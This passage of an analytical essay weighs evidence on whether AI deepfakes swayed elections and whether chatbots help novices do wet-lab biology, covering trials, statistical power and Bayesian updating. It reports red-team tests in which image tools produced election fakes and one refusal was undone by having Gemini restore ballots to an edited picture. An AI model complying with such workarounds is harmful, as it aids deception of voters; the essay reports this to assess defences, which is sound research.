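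All of these counts start from items that somebody identified as AI, so they would miss a fake that fooled everyone. Outsiders also can't see most of what people forward to their friends, which is how a trader in Jaipur, India, told reporters he had received AI-generated memes (Michigan Public, 2024). The counts can also include items that weren't made with AI. *WIRED* had listed one video as AI-generated when it showed a hired stage actor.

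These blind spots matter more for local races than for national elections. A fake that swings a national election has to reach many people, including some who will check it, so the counts are good evidence that this rarely or never happened in the countries they cover. The counts are much weaker evidence about a fake that reaches a few thousand voters in a close local race.

### Cases where a fake may have changed votes

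In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Tuquero reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording for a political consultant in 20 minutes for $1. The call shows that almost anyone can imitate a president and reach voters at home, but not that it kept anyone from voting. Kapoor and Narayanan are skeptical that it did, since listeners had to believe that the president was phoning in person to ask them not to vote. They add that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. Someone with the list of numbers dialed could learn more by comparing those people's turnout with that of similar voters who got no call, much as Kim and colleagues did with the suppression ads of 2016.

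Slovakia voted on September 30, 2023. Two days earlier, a recording had spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. But Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours before a vote, so the denials had less chance to spread. Šimečka's party came second, about five points behind the winner. To have decided the outcome, the recording must have accounted for the whole gap, for instance by moving one voter in forty from Šimečka's party to the winner's. We can't tell from the result alone whether it did, because a party can lose by five points for many reasons. It is clearer that releasing a lie just before a period of silence gives it an advantage, whether or not it was made with AI.

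Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The documents were mainly about networks of accounts and undeclared payments for promotion, although people sometimes cite the case as an election that AI ruined. Those are ways of getting material to people, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the hard part. The case also shows a limit of counting deepfakes, because the operation that led to the annulment might not have added a single entry to the list.

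### Why so little harm appeared

If the counts are roughly right and deepfakes changed no national result in 2024, at least five explanations could account for this, and they lead to different expectations about later elections.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | Harm will come once more people try | See whether harm rises with the number of fakes |
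| Weak fakes | Harm will come once the tools are good enough | Show random groups the same false claim as text, as a crude edit and as a deepfake |
| Little demand | Better tools will change little | See whether new fakes add to the false stories people see or replace older kinds |
| Working defences | Harm will come if the defences go | Compare periods when popular AI tools refused more with periods when they refused less |
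| Wrong measure | The harm has already happened | Test whether people still believe real footage |

Attempts seem to have been rare. Before the British vote, the Turing Institute found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to the news site TechInformed. Campaigns' caution may be part of the reason. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), political scientist Travis Ridout, who codirects the Wesleyan Media Project, a tracker of American campaign ads, said campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and their supporters' reactions. But a fake that nobody shares rarely gets onto a researcher's list, so a low count can mean that few people tried or that many tried and failed. Researchers could use the platforms' own data to tell which happened, and *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell,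 2025) reports a call for a rule requiring platforms to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

The fakes may also have been too poor to convince anyone. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College cowrote a study that found AI images spread less than traditional memes during the American campaign. Chang also told Tuquero that accounts with large followings used AI less, so the images may have spread less because of who posted them. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a lack of realism held the fakes back, because people already spread very crude material, including video game footage passed off as real. They make an exception for financial scams, where a better video could well convince more victims. The fakes have since improved. In 2025 elections, CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, found more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk, as well as attempts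 to reduce turnout.

Kapoor and Narayanan think demand limited misinformation. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, so a false story mostly reaches people who agree with it and will accept a crude version, while opponents won't believe even a polished one. The best-known falsehood of the American campaign, Donald Trump and JD Vance's claim that Haitians in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, fits this account. AI images then spread to illustrate a story people were already telling. A video that analysts tied to a Russian network used an actor, not AI, to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

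If demand is the limit, better AI will change little. The scenario would also fail OpenAI's criterion that the harm must not already be possible with existing tools. But the account doesn't rule out every route to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say it may apply best to polarized, close races in which both sides can reach voters about equally well. It also deals with political beliefs, and a false report that the polling station has moved can make someone miss the vote without changing any of those beliefs. Fakes can also make supporters angrier without converting anyone. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that they seemed to stir up hostility between the parties quite effectively.

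Schiff also believes the precautions worked. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, TikTok labeled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI stopped users from generating images of real people. NBC News, which Tuquero cites, reported that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of presidential candidates before Election Day.

It is hard to say how many deceptions those refusals prevented. Most of the people who asked probably wanted a joke. Yet if one request in a thousand came from someone who meant to mislead voters, ChatGPT refused to make 250 fakes, more than six times the number of deceptive cases in *WIRED*'s worldwide list. The refusals may also have prevented none, because people could try another tool. Meta's chatbot, for example, easily produced images that could have supported the story about pets. Researchers could test this by counting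 fakes before and after a popular tool loosens its rules. The total should rise if refusals matter and stay about the same if people simply switch tools.

American intelligence officials gave some support to both explanations. In September 2024 the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which assesses foreign influence aimed at the United States, said that AI had not "revolutionized" such operations. It said foreign actors would still have to get around the restrictions on AI tools, avoid detection and deliver the content to the right people. The first two obstacles are defences, which can weaken, but delivery is the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan described, and it would remain even if every AI company dropped its rules.

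Deepfakes may also have caused harm by making real evidence easier to dismiss, which a count of fakes cannot measure. Trump said that a real montage of his gaffes and a real photograph of a Harris crowd were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, gave the same excuse when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "liar's dividend" for politicians' ability to dismiss genuine recordings because deepfakes exist. A speaker in the Michigan Public report described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up".

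Widespread doubt would be a serious harm, but a different one from deepfakes deciding an election. Anyone who switches to predicting doubt after 2024 has a new scenario, which needs its own links and its own test. Researchers could show people real footage every year and record how many believe it. They would also have to separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of warnings about deepfakes. In a March 2026 Marist survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated content to spread misinformation about the midterms, and some of them may have expected it because of such warnings.

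### The 2026 midterms as a second test

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was tiny. The Wesleyan Media Project detected less than $50,000 of such spending that year, Rogelberg reports. If it had overlooked just $1 million, the increase would be less than 200-fold. AI-generated ads also accounted for only about 1.6% of political ad spending on the 2025–26 elections, which totaled $12.06 billion according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026).

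The growth is still real. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the researchers find ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having coders look for AI visuals. They found 33 ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by October 11. They call their totals an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and it is often impossible to tell whether an ad's makers used AI. The spending doesn't measure deception, because the totals include ads in which AI merely supplied a stock image, such as a handshake, along with ads that attribute invented words to an opponent.

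Some of the candidates who used AI lost. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that Steve Hilton, who appeared in one ad as a gladiator, failed to become governor of California. A lost race can't show that the ads don't work. Suppose an AI ad is worth one percentage point, and ten candidates who are five points behind run it. All ten lose by four points instead of five, and anyone who counts only victories concludes that the ad did nothing. If ten candidates with a five-point lead run a useless ad, all ten win, and the same person concludes that the ad worked.

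Comparing many races doesn't isolate the effect of AI ads either. Candidates who are losing may be more willing to gamble on an unusual ad, which would make AI ads look less effective than they are. Deck also notes that about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Comparing candidates who used AI with candidates who didn't is therefore largely a comparison of Republicans with Democrats, and would mostly measure how well each party did that year.

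In May, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said there was "a lot more fear" about AI's effects in politics than evidence of them (Dartmouth, 2026). There was still more fear than evidence once the votes were in. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an account of a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, says that fundamental questions remain about how effective the technology is.

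### Batman and the fake Talarico

Even a perfect study of the midterm ads would be weak evidence about the original scenario if the ads weren't trying to fool anyone. Many of them relied on humor and exaggeration, according to Amos. In one, Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman. Voters can see that this isn't real, so if the ad persuades them, it does so in the same way as a cartoon. A finding that such ads change no votes would be useful to a campaign manager, but it would be little help in assessing the risk from forged evidence.

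Openly artificial content can still matter. Michigan Public reports that the Indonesian party Golkar posted a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Prabowo Subianto, the former general who won the presidential race and has been accused of human rights abuses, also softened his image with likable AI cartoons of himself. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, found that campaigns in Pakistan, India and Indonesia used AI more than others, but mostly without meaning to deceive. For instance, jailed candidates used it to address voters. The deepfake scenario doesn't describe whatever influence this material had, because that scenario depends on people mistaking a fake for the real thing.

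The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad in which a realistic AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and call radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) points out that Talarico never filmed it. The ad carried a disclosure in small, faint type. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told the Californian television station KEYT that he hadn't noticed the disclosure on first viewing. He also argued that even if Talarico had written the words in old posts, watching him read them aloud affects people differently and can reasonably count as deceptive.

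Other ads invented more. PolitiFact describes one by the group Citizens for Sanity that had Talarico proclaim that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurried three children past. An ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up speech about God and gender. In the Wesleyan Media Project's October count, more than 70% of the AI ads carried no disclaimer. Ridout told Rogelberg that false claims in such ads may influence voters even when they recognize the ad as AI. If so, classifying ads as honest or deceptive by whether people can spot the AI misses part of the effect, and an experiment should measure what viewers believe about the candidate afterwards.

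### Whether the defences held

The 2026 midterms also offer some evidence on whether defences explain the absence of harm in 2024. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every image, video and audio tool they tested produced convincing false content. One picture showed a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. Some refusals were easy to undo. When the video company Runway's tool replaced the ballots in a scene with ordinary mail, the researchers uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back at their request.

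Safeguards varied by company and by month. By October, ChatGPT had become stricter, answering requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on images, as it had in the spring, and Meta's chatbot made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Tim Harper of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology called on social media platforms to renew their 2024 election safety commitments, according to The American Prospect (2026).

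If refusals by AI tools had been the main thing holding back deceptive fakes in 2024, the leaks of 2026 should have let more of them through. Researchers could check this by counting deceptive fakes from the midterms, using the same collection method as *WIRED*'s list and keeping the campaigns' own advertising separate. A large rise would favor defences or a lack of attempts as the explanation for 2024. A small rise would favor Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, although defences that kept working could also account for it. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Some outlets had published the invented journalists' work before OpenAI stopped the operation, and a list of deepfakes would have missed it because it consisted of text.

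The maintainers of a threat framework can already reject the forecast that deepfakes would decide major elections in 2024. The evidence doesn't justify rejecting forecasts about a fake released on the eve of a close local vote, or about false instructions on how to vote, because few of the counts could have detected either. Maintainers should also record which explanation for the absence of harm they rely on, because a decision based on good defences needs review whenever a company relaxes its rules, while one based on low demand can stand even if image generators improve.

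A campaign could measure what AI adds to an ad by running an AI ad in randomly chosen television markets and a conventional ad with the same message in the others. A platform could withhold AI ads from randomly chosen users, as Meta did with all political ads in 2020. Researchers can't ethically release deceptive fakes into a real election, so they would have to use records of who saw each fake before the platform removed it to compare those people with similar users who happened not to see it.

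## Reading an experiment that finds no effect, with AI help for novice biologists as the example

Researchers can choose at random which novices use a chatbot in a laboratory, which they couldn't do with countries and deepfakes in 2024. If the novices with the chatbot do better by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. A null result, a finding of no clear effect, is harder to interpret because it may mean that AI doesn't help or that the test couldn't have detected the help.

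### The first measurements of uplift

Neither the class exercise that Soice and colleagues described in 2023 nor Amodei's testimony that summer included a comparison with people who had only a search engine, so neither could show uplift. RAND and OpenAI each published an early comparison of this kind in January 2024.

At RAND, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had 36 people play attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. They worked in teams, some with only the internet and others with the internet and one of two language models. On average, teams with one model wrote slightly worse plans than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other wrote slightly better ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study compared far fewer than 36 plans because people worked in teams. The models also refused some requests, so the study tested them with their safeguards and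 is weaker evidence about a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also got GPT-4. The experts got a version that refused less. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. When a study compares about 25 people with GPT-4 to about 25 without it, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from GPT-4.

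Both studies assessed only written plans. Someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, and researchers need a laboratory to test that.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

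Participants got a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

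Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse on this measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks, which look better for AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
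| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group grew them about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without it. That comparison deserves less weight because the groups were random only at the start, and the people who kept attending with AI may differ from those who kept attending without it.

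People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted successive steps, and a few capable people could put their group ahead at many of them. The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is a reason to expect modest help but doesn't establish it.

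The trial was also easier than a real attempt at misuse in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also let participants work on the tasks separately, and it simplified some of them. But participants couldn't ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. They had at most 156 hours, and only four hours of training in using a chatbot. Success rates outside the trial could therefore be higher or lower, and so could the difference that AI makes.

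### How many people a trial needs

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Active Site had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. That required about 75 people per group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the forecasters they surveyed also expected the novices to do better than they did.

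Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. Odds are successes divided by failures, and when success is this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the success rate. Even if AI had this effect, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

The number of people needed in each group depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, that a study has to tell apart:

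n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To tell 5% from 10%, a study needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 people per group (a slightly more exact formula gives 435). To tell 5% from 25%, it needs only about 46 per group, because the difference is four times as large and the formula squares it. Active Site's groups were therefore big enough to detect the kind of large increase that Soice and colleagues feared, but far too small to detect a doubling of a novice's small chance of success.

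An even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten employees with no laboratory experience attempt a multi-day procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The results favored AI but weren't statistically significant, and with so few people they were unlikely to be. If each group had five people, and four succeeded with AI and one without it, the P-value would still be 0.21. A pilot that small can show whether the tasks are too hard, which might have helped Active Site avoid its low completion rates.

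Researchers can also gain statistical power by measuring a more common outcome. Active Site points out that when about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes would have put its AI group ahead. Steps that about half the participants complete give a steadier comparison, but they measure the harm less directly, since someone who completes two of the three core tasks hasn't made a virus.

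### Showing that an effect is small

The trial's main result had a P-value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, about 76% of such trials would favor AI at least as much as this one did. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI is useless. Large P-values are common both when AI has no effect and when it helps but the study is small.

In the Active Site trial, novices with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the data are compatible with anything from under 2% to about 17% succeeding with it. The 2020 experiment on Meta's political ads also found no effect, but that experiment was large enough to rule out all but a tiny change in opinions of Trump, which someone maintaining a risk framework could call negligible. The Active Site result is too imprecise to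 justify calling AI's effect on novice biologists negligible.

To show that an effect is small, researchers use equivalence testing. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the effect lies inside that margin. By convention they use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error at each end. Researchers can't get a reassuring answer by running a small trial, because the interval will be too wide to fit inside the margin.

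For a weapons scenario, only the upper end of the interval matters. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the upper end of Active Site's 90% interval at about 2.2 times a novice's chances without AI. If the keeper of a framework had decided in advance that AI would have to triple those chances to matter, the trial would show that the models of mid-2025 fell short. The trial leaves the question open if doubling is enough to matter, and settling it would take a much larger trial. If AI makes no difference and about 6% of people succeed either way, researchers would need roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

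Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. A ratio means little without the raw numbers, so the keeper would need to choose a margin for the success rates as well as the ratio, on a task as close to the real harm as researchers can safely test.

### Better answers on a screen

Other researchers found large effects with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

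The multiplier makes the novices sound more capable than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and not using it, and the other 47 did the coding tasks. Still, even the low end of the interval is well above 1, so AI clearly helped.

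The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written plans. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure. The institute also found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". But this second finding doesn't measure uplift, since five of Active Site's novices completed all the core tasks without a language model.

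These results don't contradict the Active Site trial, because they concern a different step in the scenario. A novice has to find out what to do and then do it by hand, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the first step. They also found that the models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help, so novices were already losing some of the benefit before they touched any equipment.

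### Why the novices failed

The novices' failure in the laboratory has two main explanations, which lead to different expectations about newer models. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. A better chatbot might not supply much of that. Or the chatbots may have given them bad advice, which a better chatbot would correct.

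Hong and colleagues found signs of both. Each group named YouTube as its most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. By the end, the AI group was less convinced than before that AI was helping, while the internet-only group was more convinced that it would have helped. The models were also often wrong about how to assemble the DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse.

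*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, re-examines that task using the participants' chats and notebooks. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. All 12 successes came from those 29, a success rate of 41%. The original records had seemed to point to tacit knowledge, because they showed that 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and had then used those.

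Sixty people requested materials. If all of them had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most skilled with their hands. Those who succeeded would still have had to complete the other two core tasks. But the estimate suggests that bad advice could account for a good part of the failures on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

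Some of their colleagues doubt that tacit knowledge was ever a strong barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn the manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. As evidence, they cite the 7,500 students who take part in an international biology competition each year and amateurs who work in home laboratories.

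Most of those students presumably have teachers, but someone working in secret may not. The Active Site trial is a better test of this argument because its novices had no teachers. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. That supports Jia and colleagues on individual skills. But only one in fifteen people in that group completed all three core tasks, so combining the skills within eight weeks was hard, even if each one is fairly easy to learn.

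If Jia and colleagues are right, novices are more dangerous than many people assumed, but AI adds less to the danger. People who can learn the basics from videos don't need a chatbot for them. AI would add more by supplying the judgment that takes years to acquire, and current models are still weak at that. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the models often had the right knowledge but had failed to use it.

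### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that it tested the wrong people, because an expert might know which hint to give and a novice wouldn't. Experts also know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. If so, AI may have been helping trained biologists for some time before any trial detects an effect on novices.

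The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. The United States would have more than 300 such people. If it has 200,000 biology PhDs, the expected number among them is 0.2, so there would probably be none. On these figures, novices would be the smaller risk only if their chance of success were less than 1/1,500 of a PhD's, which it may well be. The critics and their opponents disagree mainly about this ratio, and nobody can estimate it without testing both groups.

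Anthropic has tested experts, though only on writing a protocol. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the 10 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the 6 people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

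A statistically significant effect can still be too small to lead to the harm. AI improved the protocols, but a single critical failure is enough to stop the procedure from working. Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures. The groups were also small enough for chance to affect the averages. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people later had with the newer Opus 4.6. This may be because the earlier group had four days for the work instead of three.

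In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, designed a defense against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. They finished in 16 hours what graders thought would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic suggested that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage, but this claim of no difference rests on six teams. If both kinds of team were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. They could also do so by chance if specialists were somewhat better. The exercise had no teams without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

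A trial with experts in a laboratory would be more useful, but there seem to be no published examples. Luca Righetti, who coauthored the Active Site study, writes in a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also vary more in skill than novices do, so random assignment could easily put the better ones in one group. One solution is to have every expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results, so differences in skill between experts would matter much less.

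### Why the result belongs to the models of 2025

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. By the time a trial like this is published, people will have begun to replace the models it tested. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

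The success rate without AI, 6.6%, will remain useful longer than the rest of the result because new models don't change it. Experts had disagreed about this rate. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size over the 6.6% rate, researchers would need about 81 people per group, so a trial as large as the first would be nearly big enough.

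Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker computer-based tests of each new model in between. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but no results with 2026 models appear to be public. Some newer tests don't involve novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's latest model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation. A developer can run a simulation before every release, but it can't show whether a person would follow the model's advice correctly. OpenAI also had no threshold for what score would be concerning, so a low score can't count as a null result.

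Researchers who repeat the Active Site trial with 2026 models should write down beforehand what result they would expect under each explanation. If bad advice held the novices back, the share of the AI group that succeeds at assembling DNA should rise from 16% toward 32% (25 of 77 people). If the models give correct advice and the share stays near 16%, the obstacle is probably practical skill, and researchers would have better grounds for applying the null result to later chatbots. They would need about 146 people per group, almost twice as many as in 2025, to distinguish 32% from the internet-only group's 18%.

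## Working out how far to lower the risk estimate

The Active Site trial found no clear benefit from AI, so the estimate of biological risk should presumably fall. The trial doesn't show how far, so whoever maintains a framework has to decide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. It treats a measurement of what AI can do as one input to a risk estimate, because the measurement leaves out who would misuse the AI and what would happen next.

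### Bayes' rule and four successes in 77

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that a rival claim is true, so a 10% chance of rain is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

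In the trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed all three core tasks, while 6.6% of those without AI did. Assume for the moment that 6.6% is exactly the rate at which novices succeed without AI. If AI makes no difference, the probability of exactly four successes in 77 is

77! ÷ (4! × 73!) × 0.066⁴ × 0.934⁷³ ≈ 17.6%.

The factorials count the ways to pick four people out of 77, and the rest is the probability that those four succeed and the other 73 fail. Putting other success rates into the formula shows how badly each one fits the result.

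| True success rate with AI | Probability of exactly 4 successes in 77 | Evidence against this rate, compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 17.6% | none |
| 10% | 6.2% | about 3 to 1 |
| 13.2% (a doubling) | 1.3% | about 13 to 1 |
| 27% (a fourfold rise) | 0.00008% | more than 200,000 to 1 |

Someone who had thought a doubling as likely as no effect should now give it odds of 1 to 13, or a probability of about 7%. Someone who had thought a rise to 10% as likely as no effect should still give that rise a probability of about 25%.

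But the 6.6% is an estimate from five successes among 76 people, and the true rate could easily be half that. A lower rate would make a doubling much more plausible. If 3.9% of novices succeed without AI and 7.8% with it, Active Site should have seen about three successes without AI and six with it. It saw five and four, which isn't far off. A single test can give much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. When we use the no-AI rate that best fits each claim to the results, the evidence against a fourfold rise drops from more than 200,000 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The evidence against a doubling drops to 2.6 to 1, and the evidence against a 50% rise drops to 1.5 to 1, which is very weak.

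A very large likelihood ratio is also justified only if the test measured the right thing. METR warns that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because participants can be slow to learn how to use it and other people may later build tools that make a model more useful. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Suppose the trial would have had a 10% chance of coming out as it did even if AI quadrupled a determined person's chances outside it. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 10 to 1, no matter how many people take part, because the result is at least a tenth as probable with that benefit as without it.

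The new odds also apply only to the link the researchers tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the laboratory trial alongside the experiment in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks. Averaging the two results would give a number that applies to neither laboratory work nor computer work.

### How 77 forecasters changed their minds

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of the trial's outcome from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it.

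The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. But the virologists mostly overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which the trial can't rule out. With groups this small, the differences between the groups' forecasts could also be due to chance.

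The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

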